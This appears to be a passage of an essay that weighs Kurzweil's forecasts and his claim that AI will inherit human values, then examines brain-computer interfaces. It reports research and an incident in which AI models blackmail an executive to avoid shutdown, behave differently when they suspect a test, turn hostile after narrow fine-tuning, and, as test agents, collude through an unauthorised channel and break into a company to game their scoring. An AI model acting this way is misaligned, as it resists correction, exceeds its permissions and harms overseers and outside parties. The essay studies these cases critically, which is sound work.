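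Graphics processors, the kind of chip AI developers use, are better value. In January 2025 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090 at $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1999 money. It performs about 105 trillion ordinary calculations per second, and Kurzweil's figure for a brain is nearly 200 times higher. If the simpler calculations he had in mind really take 100 times less computing work, the card comes within a factor of two of his figure. Chips perform the low-precision arithmetic of neural networks much faster than ordinary arithmetic, but not 100 times faster.

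Kurzweil's forecast of how fast computing per dollar would grow has held up less well than his forecast of its level. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, studied 470 graphics processors released from 2006 to 2021 and found that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Kurzweil's fitted curve implies a doubling about every year over that period. The slower rate does little to weaken his forecast of human-level AI in 2029, which needs only roughly enough hardware, but it weakens his forecast of the Singularity in 2045 much more. Going from one brain's worth of computing per $1,000 to ten billion brains' worth takes about 33 doublings, or more than 80 years at the measured rate.

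AI has nevertheless improved quickly, partly because companies have spent far more on chips and found better ways to train models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a length of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). This length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

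Kurzweil's law predicts that the doubling time will shorten, but the evidence for this is shaky. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found a doubling time of a little over four months for METR's stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. By May 2026 the best model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The tasks are mostly computing work with a clear test of success, so a long time horizon does not mean that a model could do a person's job for that many hours.

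Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is close to the same rate. The index therefore shows one acceleration followed by steady progress, whereas under Kurzweil's law progress would keep accelerating. However, the index's points have no natural unit, and combining the tests differently could produce a curve of a different shape.

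### Machines on time, bodies late

Kurzweil's forecasts about machine intelligence look good on the whole. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. Since 1999 he has said that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029, a date most experts at the time thought far too early. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a chatbot at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a human character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires interviews lasting hours, a much harder test, but 2029 no longer seems an eccentric date.

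His forecasts about bodies and brains have gone badly. He predicted that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019, but Future and Cosmos gives the actual figure as 78.9 years. He also predicted nanobots in human brains by the 2030s. That forecast has not failed yet, but nobody has done it, and Subsense has only tested its much simpler particles in mice. Existing implants help some paralysed people control computers, but they are far from expanding anyone's mental abilities.

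Kurzweil's own theory suggests a reason for the difference. By 2010 he was saying that the law applies only to information technologies and not, for example, to razors. He thought medicine had just become an information technology because scientists could now read the genome, and the cost of reading it had halved every year. But cheaper gene reading does not make a treatment safe. Researchers still have to give it to people and wait, because the body heals, scars and ages at its own speed. Similarly, engineers can quickly improve a brain interface's chips and software, but they cannot speed up changes in the tissue around it.

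If the forecasts were all late by the same amount, the case for merger would not suffer much, since every date could move back ten years without changing the order, but delays on only one side would change it.

### Could AI build the missing technologies?

The best reply is that the lag is temporary. If AI can soon do the work of many scientists, it will solve the problems that are delaying brain interfaces and nanotechnology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. With progress at roughly that rate, Kurzweil's forecast of nanobots in the 2030s could still come true, even though human researchers working alone would miss that date.

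I think this is a serious argument, but it depends, among other things, on a shortage of intelligence being what holds the work back. Amodei himself listed other limits, including slow experiments, scarce data and the rules for clinical trials. Better designs would mean fewer failed trials, and an AI might learn enough about the brain to replace some experiments with simulations. But someone would still have to check that an implant was safe after five years in a living brain.

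AI would also have to stay near the level at which it can do this research until people have the devices. If development and trials took five years and METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, the horizon would double 15 times and become about 33,000 times longer. That extrapolation is unreliable, but even a much slower trend would leave the AI that designed the implant far behind the newest models by the time patients received it. Governments or companies could hold AI back while medicine caught up, but Kurzweil and Altman have generally assumed that nobody will.

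Finally, the AI has to build what people ask for. An AI that understands the brain well enough to link it safely to a computer could also design a link that serves its own goals, and human engineers might not notice. People would have to be confident of the AI's goals before they let it work on their brains.

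## Would AI that grows out of human civilization share human values?

Kurzweil thinks people have good reason to trust the goals of future AI because it will get its values from the human civilisation that produces it. If he is right, nobody needs to solve the design problem that Yudkowsky set himself, and Moravec's view of machines as our children gains the support it lacked.

### Kurzweil's argument

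In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that AI was emerging from many separate efforts and would end up inside people's bodies and brains, so it "will reflect our values because it will be us". He wanted an open free market to develop it in small steps, each of which customers could accept or refuse. He thought no purely technical safeguard would work and that the best plan, which he admitted sounded vague, was to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in the society that would produce the machines.

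Kurzweil (2006) added that engineers would derive intelligent machines from the workings of the brain, so the machines would not arrive like invaders from elsewhere. He granted that his plan was not foolproof.

Kurzweil's best-known reply to people who feared AI is "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence", an essay TIME published in December 2014, after warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. He wrote that one or two billion people already had AI, unlike in films, where one or two groups fight over "the AI". He said ours was already a human-machine civilisation, and concluded that keeping AI safe depended most on improving governance and social institutions. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) kept most of this and spelled out the market argument that companies have strong incentives to make AI beneficial because they build it to solve people's problems.

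The argument has four premises:

- People build AI out of human knowledge, so it absorbs human values along with the facts.
- Buyers decide which AI succeeds, so it comes to serve what they value.
- AI stays spread among billions of users, so nobody can impose one set of values on the rest.
- AI becomes part of people's own minds, so its values are theirs.

Only the premise about human knowledge concerns an AI's goals. Markets and wide use could protect people even from an AI with odd goals, as long as customers can refuse it and no single system dominates. The premise about people's own minds depends on brain interfaces that nobody has built. Kurzweil also weakened that premise in 2024 by conceding that the new methods will enhance our intelligence "regardless of our values", so a cruel person who merged with a machine would become more capable but remain cruel.

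When Kurzweil first argued that AI would grow out of human knowledge, he expected engineers to copy the brain's design, and a machine built that way might have had something like the brain's capacity for affection. Language models instead learned from human writing, which describes affection but may not give them the capacity for it. Under the orthogonality thesis, nothing guarantees that these models care about people. Kurzweil needs only the weaker claim that AI made this way usually turns out well, which people can test.

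### "But which of us?"

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, liked Kurzweil's book but thought it neglected the dangers of AI. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) responded to the claim that AI "will be us" by asking, "But which of us?" He expected it to be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later if the powerful allowed it. He thought unregulated AI would extend existing military and economic competition until the intelligence gap between some people and others was wider than the current gap between people and their pets.

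Hibbard compared AI to nuclear weapons, which humans also build and control. By Kurzweil's reasoning, he argued, the control of nuclear weapons already reflects our values and needs no regulation. Hibbard also noted that Kurzweil did not trust openness in every case. In October 2005, Kurzweil and Bill Joy had argued in The New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

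In 2024 Kurzweil called AI "inherently dual-use", and gave the example of a drone that could deliver medicine to a hospital and later an explosive to the same hospital. That weakens a reply he could otherwise make, that a virus genome is mostly useful for harm and AI mostly for good. Hibbard's comparison with nuclear weapons fits less well in another way, because ordinary people use AI every day but never use nuclear weapons. The dispute then returns to whether using AI gives them any control over it.

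In *two questions for Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that the values of some humans have caused great misery for others, so most people might not want a society in which a few people became radically more intelligent and kept their competitive instincts. This objection holds even if AI inherits human values perfectly.

### What markets reward, and who has control

Buyers reward an AI for what they notice and like, which is not always what is good for them, and people who are not customers have no say. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse foolish ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users in small trials seemed to like the result. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly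 off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

The episode also supports Kurzweil a little, because public complaints got the update withdrawn quickly. Markets can correct a fault that users notice within days, but they are much less likely to correct one that takes years to show or that benefits the user at someone else's expense.

It also shows that many people can use an AI without having control over it. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when one company's update changed how it behaved towards all of them. Kurzweil's 2014 picture of AI in a billion hands is accurate about how many people have access through their phones, but a small number of companies train the strongest models and decide how they behave. A fault shared by those models would spread as widely as the models are used.

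Kurzweil favoured open-source data and algorithms in a conversation published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. This would partly address the worry about concentrated power, because companies that let anyone download a model give up some control over it. But the people who download it can retrain it for any purpose, including harm, which brings back Hibbard's worry about the values of some humans.

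### Models learn human moral concepts

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. In post-training, they use examples and ratings to adjust its behavior until it acts as a useful assistant.

Early writers on AI risk doubted that a machine could even learn what people mean by good. Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness, for instance from faces and voices, and then value it. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that a machine might conclude from its examples that it should fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

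Language models have removed much of that doubt, at least for ordinary cases. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compared people's moral ratings of 68 sentences with those of three models. The ratings correlated at between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. However, a sentence's moral content affected how one model rated its grammar, which did not happen with people.

Models seem to get their moral concepts from the human writing they are pretrained on rather than from post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside models for five kinds of moral concern that psychologists distinguish: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All five already had separate representations after pretraining, and post-training only rearranged them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, got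 moral judgements out of pretrained models without human labels by searching for the set of answers that were most consistent with one another according to the model. Training models on those answers worked as well as training on human labels, or better.

This is good evidence for part of Kurzweil's premise about human knowledge. An AI trained on human writing learns human moral concepts without anyone having to program them in one by one.

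The judgements that models make with these concepts are less steady. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, inserted 60 emotionally charged but morally irrelevant images and stories into standard moral tests. These shifted the models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with an obvious answer. Psychologists have found a similar weakness in people, whose moral judgement can be affected by the smell of cinnamon rolls. But it would be a flaw in a superintelligence that people had to trust.

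### From knowing what is good to doing it

Moravec's robots could know what people value without caring about it, because their predictions and their goals were separate. The two are not cleanly separated in a language model, which acts by producing text. If the model can predict what a kind and honest assistant would write next, and it has been trained to play that role, it will write what such an assistant would write.

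This is probably the best argument for Kurzweil's view, and much better than any he could have made in 2005. But the model also learned from human writing how liars, flatterers and blackmailers behave, so much depends on which character it takes on.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI affects how models trained on it behave. They trained four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters), changing only the text about AI in the training data. They then put each version in thousands of imaginary situations as an AI assistant and made it choose between a good action and a bad one that would bring it some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's goals.

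| Training text | Bad choices, main questions | Bad choices, questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text. The first column of results covers situations that appeared in those documents, and the second covers situations that did not, so the good examples taught the model something broader than a list of answers. The effect also remained after a standard round of post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

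The experiment supports Kurzweil's general idea, because what a civilisation writes about AI does affect how the AI behaves. But it doesn't support his confidence about the outcome. A model trained on ordinary human writing, including stories and warnings about dangerous machines, chose badly 45% of the time. That is close to chance, so it is better evidence of indifference than of malice. The good result came from documents that the researchers had other language models write for the purpose, almost 15 million of them counting the bad examples. This method is closer to the deliberate design Yudkowsky had in mind in 2001 than to inheritance.

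The experiment is also limited because its models were far smaller than the leading ones, each question offered only two choices, and the post-training left out methods that the big companies now use. Nobody knows whether 1% of the text would be enough to shape the behavior of a much more capable system over long tasks.

### Values in real conversations

Developers say what values they want their models to have, but researchers have also studied the values that models show in use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, analysed a week of conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from February 2025. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement. They used Claude models to label the values behind each answer and found 3,307 different ones.

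The values Claude expressed most often were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Claude supported the user's values, strongly or mildly, in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. The strongest resistance usually came when users wanted something harmful, and Claude then often appealed to honesty or to preventing harm. In a few conversations, Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality, which the researchers took as a sign that users had bypassed the safeguards.

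These results are encouraging. They show that a company can sell a widely used AI that mostly behaves decently, which fits Kurzweil's view of markets. They also show that the behaviour comes from training as much as from the shared culture he emphasises. The most common values are those of a good employee, and the researchers found that they fit the helpful, honest and harmless ideal that Anthropic trains towards.

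The study doesn't show how deep Claude's decency goes, because it measured what Claude wrote, mainly in conversations where being decent required no sacrifice. Claude models also did the labelling, and the researchers acknowledge that these models might be inclined to see helpfulness in Claude's answers. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time. That makes gross error unlikely but doesn't remove the possible bias, since the reviewers were checking values that Claude had already proposed.

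### Whose values the models inherit

Hibbard's question has a measurable answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, put almost 1,500 opinion-poll questions to nine language models and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models' answers differed from the general American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Post-training with human ratings moved models towards the views of people who were liberal, wealthy and well educated.

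The skew is wider across countries. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compared a model's answers to survey questions with those of people around the world. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled its people's (a correlation of −0.70). Both studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones may differ in detail. But the causes of the skew remain, since some people still write far more of the internet than others, and a few companies still choose the raters.

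In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, and found differences in values that nobody seems to have chosen. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use it in post-training to steer a language model towards answers that people prefer. They usually make one by training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers.

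Researchers gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at how they scored every possible word. Models built on Llama tended to favor words about achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma tended to favor words about relationships. In one pair that the same developer trained on the same human preferences, the Gemma version scored "Love" highest and the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest.

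The researchers traced the difference to the original models. When they trained their own reward models on identical preferences, the gap narrowed, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to close most of it. Another team's reward models, which used a different method, still had a gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

Scores for single words are a crude measure of values. Still, the study supports inheritance, perhaps more strongly than suits Kurzweil's argument. Pretraining passes on values that later training has trouble changing, and two companies that both train on human writing pass on different values. Love and freedom are both human values, so a machine could inherit both and still settle a conflict between them in a way that many people would reject.

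### How narrow training can spoil a model

A trained model's good behavior can also be fragile. In a 2025 paper called *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

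In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security, and training on the same code did not make the model behave badly. This suggests that the original model picked up the bad intention implied by its examples. OpenAI researchers later found a pattern inside models that did behave badly after such training. The pattern was also strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, and the researchers called it a toxic persona.

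The model may have learned from human writing that someone who secretly sabotages a customer is probably bad in other ways too. That would be a reasonable inference about people, and the model applied it to itself. Inheriting human ideas made things worse here, because the model learned our idea of a villain along with our idea of a good assistant.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 follow-up, describes the further training as wearing away the internal structures that maintain a model's good behaviour, and concludes that developers need to build sturdier ones. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect it from this kind of damage. The OpenAI team was more hopeful about repair and restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, but this works only if someone notices the damage.

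### When an agent's goals conflict with its operators' goals

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that answer questions. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models that could act on their own. Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented company and gave them harmless business goals. In one test, the model read that an executive would shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system with different goals. It also read that the executive was having an affair.

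Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage, its rate fell to 37%. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, and 7% of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test.

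These figures do not measure the odds of blackmail in an office. The researchers wrote the story so that blackmail was the obvious way out, and Anthropic said that it knew of no such case in real use. The affair and the deadline make the story resemble a thriller, and a system that learned from fiction may have continued the plot. That explanation is a poor defence of Kurzweil, because if models learn from our stories how a cornered character behaves, people will have to make sure that the models are never put in that position.

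The results bear most directly on the premise about human knowledge. All 16 models had learned from human writing that blackmail is wrong, and some of them wrote that it was before going ahead. Acting against a moral concept one holds is a common human failing, and on present evidence AI has inherited our concepts and faults more reliably than our goodwill. Goodwill has improved mainly where developers trained for it. Later in 2025 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in such tests, though it also remarked more often that it might be in a test.

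### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability did serious harm outside the test. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had set up communication through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them, and stealing the answers was less important.

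The agents' task was to hack, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hundreds of them did so just to get a good mark, which is also why human students cheat. METR's account does not suggest that the agents hated people. The other 500 or so did not join in, though that alone does not show that they had scruples about it.

The break-in counts against Kurzweil's premises about wide use and markets. He expected AI to be safe because many people would have it, but during those days nobody controlled these agents. The company that owned them did not know what they were doing, and its customers could not accept or refuse them because the agents were not yet a product. Most of the strongest systems will spend time inside a company before anyone can buy them, so market acceptance cannot be the first safeguard.

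Kurzweil's fallback was to rely on institutions, and some of them worked. Hugging Face reported the attack, OpenAI investigated and paused part of its training for two weeks, and outside researchers published what they found. They acted after the damage was done, and it was small enough to recover from. By Kurzweil's rule that the greater intelligence prevails, such institutions are useful only while AI is weak enough for people to catch and correct.

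## Could human augmentation keep pace with machine intelligence?

People could keep catching and correcting AI mistakes for longer if they became more capable. Musk thinks their main limit is bandwidth, the speed of the link between brain and computer.

Even a brain-computer link that worked perfectly could fail to protect people. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling every few months, so a one-time increase in human ability is not enough. Either human ability has to keep rising at a similar pace, or people need a role in the work that stays useful however capable the machines become.

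### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode next to a neuron can pick up its spikes, while one on the brain's surface picks up the combined activity of many thousands of neurons. Software called a decoder turns this activity into instructions for a computer.

To train the decoder, engineers have a paralysed participant watch a cursor move across a screen and try to move her hand along with it. Because they know which movement she is attempting at each moment, the software can learn to match patterns of brain activity to directions. After training, the cursor follows the movements she attempts. Speech decoders work in much the same way. The participant tries to say sentences shown on a screen, the decoder estimates which basic sounds she is attempting, and a language model identifies the most likely words.

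These implants mostly read the commands the brain sends to the muscles. Scientists can label these signals most easily because they can ask a person to attempt a movement and record the resulting brain activity, but they have no similar way to label a half-formed idea.

The companies disagree about how close the electrodes should be to the neurons. Neuralink opens the skull, and its surgical robot inserts 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, into the brain. A coin-sized device sends their signals to a phone or computer. Synchron passes a mesh of electrodes called the Stentrode through a vein until it lies beside the part of the brain that controls movement. This avoids opening the skull, but the electrodes pick up a weaker and less detailed signal.

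### What patients can do with implants

Neuralink scores cursor control with a game in which the player clicks on whichever square of a grid lights up. The score is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, each correct click is worth about 10.3 bits, so a score of 10 means roughly one correct click per second.

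ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* puts the score of the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, at almost 10. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, that several patients have reached that range, and that one passed 10 in his first week. If Neuralink's own figures are right, the implant gives some paralysed people about the same control of a cursor as able-bodied people have with a mouse. But the highest score at Neuralink, 17.1, belongs to a former employee who had no implant.

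Devices worn outside the head do far worse than implants because the skull weakens the signal. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for one such device, against about 5 to 6 for a mouse.

The speech trials have been more impressive. Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) at Stanford worked with a woman who had lost intelligible speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Sean Metzger and colleagues (2023) in San Francisco worked with a woman paralysed by a brainstem stroke, and Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) in Davis worked with a man who had ALS. To put their results on one scale, the last column of the table below assumes five letters per word and one bit per letter, roughly the information content of English text, and ignores errors.

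| Trial | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | 128, in the brain | 125,000 | 62 | 24% | 5.2 |
| Metzger and colleagues | 253, on its surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25% | 6.5 |
| Card and colleagues | 256, in the brain | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |

The man in Davis was slower partly because he spoke at his own pace in real conversations. He later used the system at home for thousands of hours, averaging about 56 words a minute. In 2025 the same laboratory decoded his attempted speech directly into a synthetic voice almost without delay, though unaided listeners understood only a little over half the words. Typing has improved too. Live in the Future reports that a man in the BrainGate trial, a long-running university study, typed 22 words a minute in 2026 by imagining tapping keys, with 1.6% of words wrong.

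A comfortable speaking rate is about 160 words a minute, or 13 bits per second, so all these patients still communicate more slowly than a healthy person talking. Implants may be able to exceed natural speech, but nobody has yet tested this, which is the part of Musk's plan that matters for keeping up with AI.

Very few people have brain-computer implants. The latest counts come from *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune article that Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua đưa máy tính vào não người* summarises in Vietnamese. About 26 people have received Neuralink's device, up from 7 a year earlier, and 15 have received Synchron's, up from 10. All of them are patients in trials. Neuralink had already counted 21 by the end of January 2026, so it seems to have added only about five in the following ten months.

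Fewer than 200 people worldwide have ever had an implanted brain interface, some only for a few days during other brain surgery, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη*.

Investors put more than $1 billion into the field in 2026, according to the same report, so money is not the main obstacle. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, describes the leading companies as moving from small feasibility studies towards the larger trials that regulators require. Chad Bouton, who runs a company developing wearable devices, told Fortune that some implants might win American approval in three or four years. Such timelines can easily slip. In November, Synchron stopped recruiting for a trial of its second-generation device because of a faulty cable between the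 implant and its electronics. According to *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, Synchron says that the fault did not endanger patients and that it now plans to redesign the whole system.

### How much a perfect link would save

Suppose a task takes a person 100 minutes, of which she spends 20 communicating with a computer and 80 thinking. An implant that transmits ten times faster cuts the 20 minutes to two, and the task takes 82. A perfect link cuts them to nothing, and the task still takes 80 minutes. She has become 1.25 times as fast. In general, if communicating takes a share c of the time and the link speeds it up s times, the whole task speeds up by

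1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

and no value of s can push this above 1/(1 − c). Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

Musk's reply, the most persuasive version of the bandwidth argument, is that the person no longer does all the thinking. Say an AI takes over 70 of the 80 minutes and finishes its share almost at once. The person now spends 20 minutes communicating and 10 thinking, so a perfect link cuts the task from 30 minutes to 10 and makes the pair three times as fast. The better AI becomes, the more of the remaining delay comes from telling it what to do and finding out what it did.

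But in this example the pair got faster mainly because the person did less. The remaining 10 minutes are her own thinking, which no link can shorten, so to speed up further, the pair has to give some of that thinking to the AI too. A fast link therefore lets someone keep pace with a machine only by letting the machine do more of the work.

### Ten bits per second

Like Musk, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate human output at about 10 bits per second, but they draw the opposite conclusion. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they argue that this is roughly the speed of human thought itself.

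Human information output can be measured by counting only the choices that change the outcome of a task. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second. How hard she strikes the keys is not counted because it doesn't change the text.

To test whether finger speed limits typists, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, while hardly moving. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards reaches about 18 bits per second. Neither takes in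 information much faster than typists put it out, which suggests that slow fingers are not the limit.

Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich inner life but can't express it fast enough. People could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as though they could do all of them at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his brain implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

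Zheng and Meister's figure is only approximate. In their table, memorising binary digits runs at about 5 bits per second and reading at 28 to 45. Speech runs at 39 when researchers count its sounds, and at 13 when Zheng and Meister allow for how predictable the words are. Other researchers have measured different stages of thought and got different answers. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts the capacity for deliberate control at only 3 to 4 bits per second, while *The restless brain* cites estimates of 100 or less for conscious awareness. These differences hardly matter for the comparison with machines, because Musk's figure for computers is a trillion bits per second.

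Critics' more serious objection is to what Zheng and Meister leave out. Case Western Reserve University (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called their findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking might run much faster. Paradromics, which makes high-capacity implants, calculates that it takes about 465 bits per second to describe fourteen groups of joints, each in one of ten positions and sampled ten times a second. In *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs*, the company argues that the case for simple voice interfaces rests on the assumption that 10 bits per second captures everything that matters.

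This is a good reason to build better implants for people who want to control a robotic body smoothly, but it gives less support to Musk's argument. A person's joints move in complicated ways when she walks, but she is not making 465 bits' worth of choices each second, and she mostly does not know what her ankles are doing. Paradromics has strong commercial reasons to think otherwise, yet it concedes that the finding seems to undermine the idea that brain interfaces will let people transcend their limits.

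The company's best result shows the same gap. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second from an animal's brain, compared with estimates of about 10 for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for devices in blood vessels. The researchers measured how well a computer could tell which sounds they had played to the animal. That is an excellent test of the hardware, but it does not measure how fast the animal could deliberately communicate.

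*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why these figures differ. Software can extract less information than an implant can record, and the person can mean and confirm even less. A brain may prepare several words before settling on one, and a decoder that transmitted all of them would be faster without conveying any more of what the speaker wanted to say.

In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74% of words correct from a large vocabulary. The decoder also picked up numbers that volunteers were silently counting and had not meant to share. To prevent this, the team made the system wait until the user thought of a password. The extra bandwidth therefore required an extra confirmation step, which users can only carry out at human speed.

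These findings don't prove that thought cannot go faster. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, and Jiang accepts that a quicker inner stream of plans may exist. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, and added that nobody really knows why it is there. Because its cause is unknown, the limit might turn out to be removable. But the bandwidth argument depends on there being a much faster stream of thought that the body can't express, and the evidence so far suggests there isn't one.

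People can communicate slowly without losing control. A president who approves or rejects a treaty transmits one bit, which may be enough if she understands the treaty. Similarly, someone supervising AI is much more likely to have trouble understanding what she is approving than saying yes or no quickly.

### Getting information into the brain

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that an implant would help people take in and understand much more, because healthy people already have excellent equipment for this. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, by his estimate, and a large part of the brain specialises in extracting meaning from them. Surgery risks infection and bleeding, and a screen provides most of the same benefits. He thought extra data would do little to speed up thinking unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that make sense of it.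 Since that means nearly the whole brain, he argued, a device that did this would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

*Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for people working with AI agents, supports his view of where the spare capacity lies. It estimates that a person can tell an agent at most around 20 bits per second, about the speed of talking, and notes that voice-to-text tools are already close to that limit. Communication from agent to person has much more spare capacity, because an agent can reply with a diagram or dashboard instead of paragraphs. Designers can improve these displays without surgery on the user.

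Musk could answer that a brain can learn to use a new kind of signal. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, are good evidence for this, because many deaf people learn to follow speech from a signal much cruder than normal hearing. But they do so with an existing hearing system. Nobody has shown that a brain can learn to use a stream of finished conclusions from an AI as if it had reached them itself.

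Jiang makes a similar point about skills. A pianist's ability depends on her own hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying her pattern of brain activity into someone else's brain would not make that person a pianist. Stimulation might help someone learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Facts may be easier to transfer than skills, but Jiang leaves that question open.

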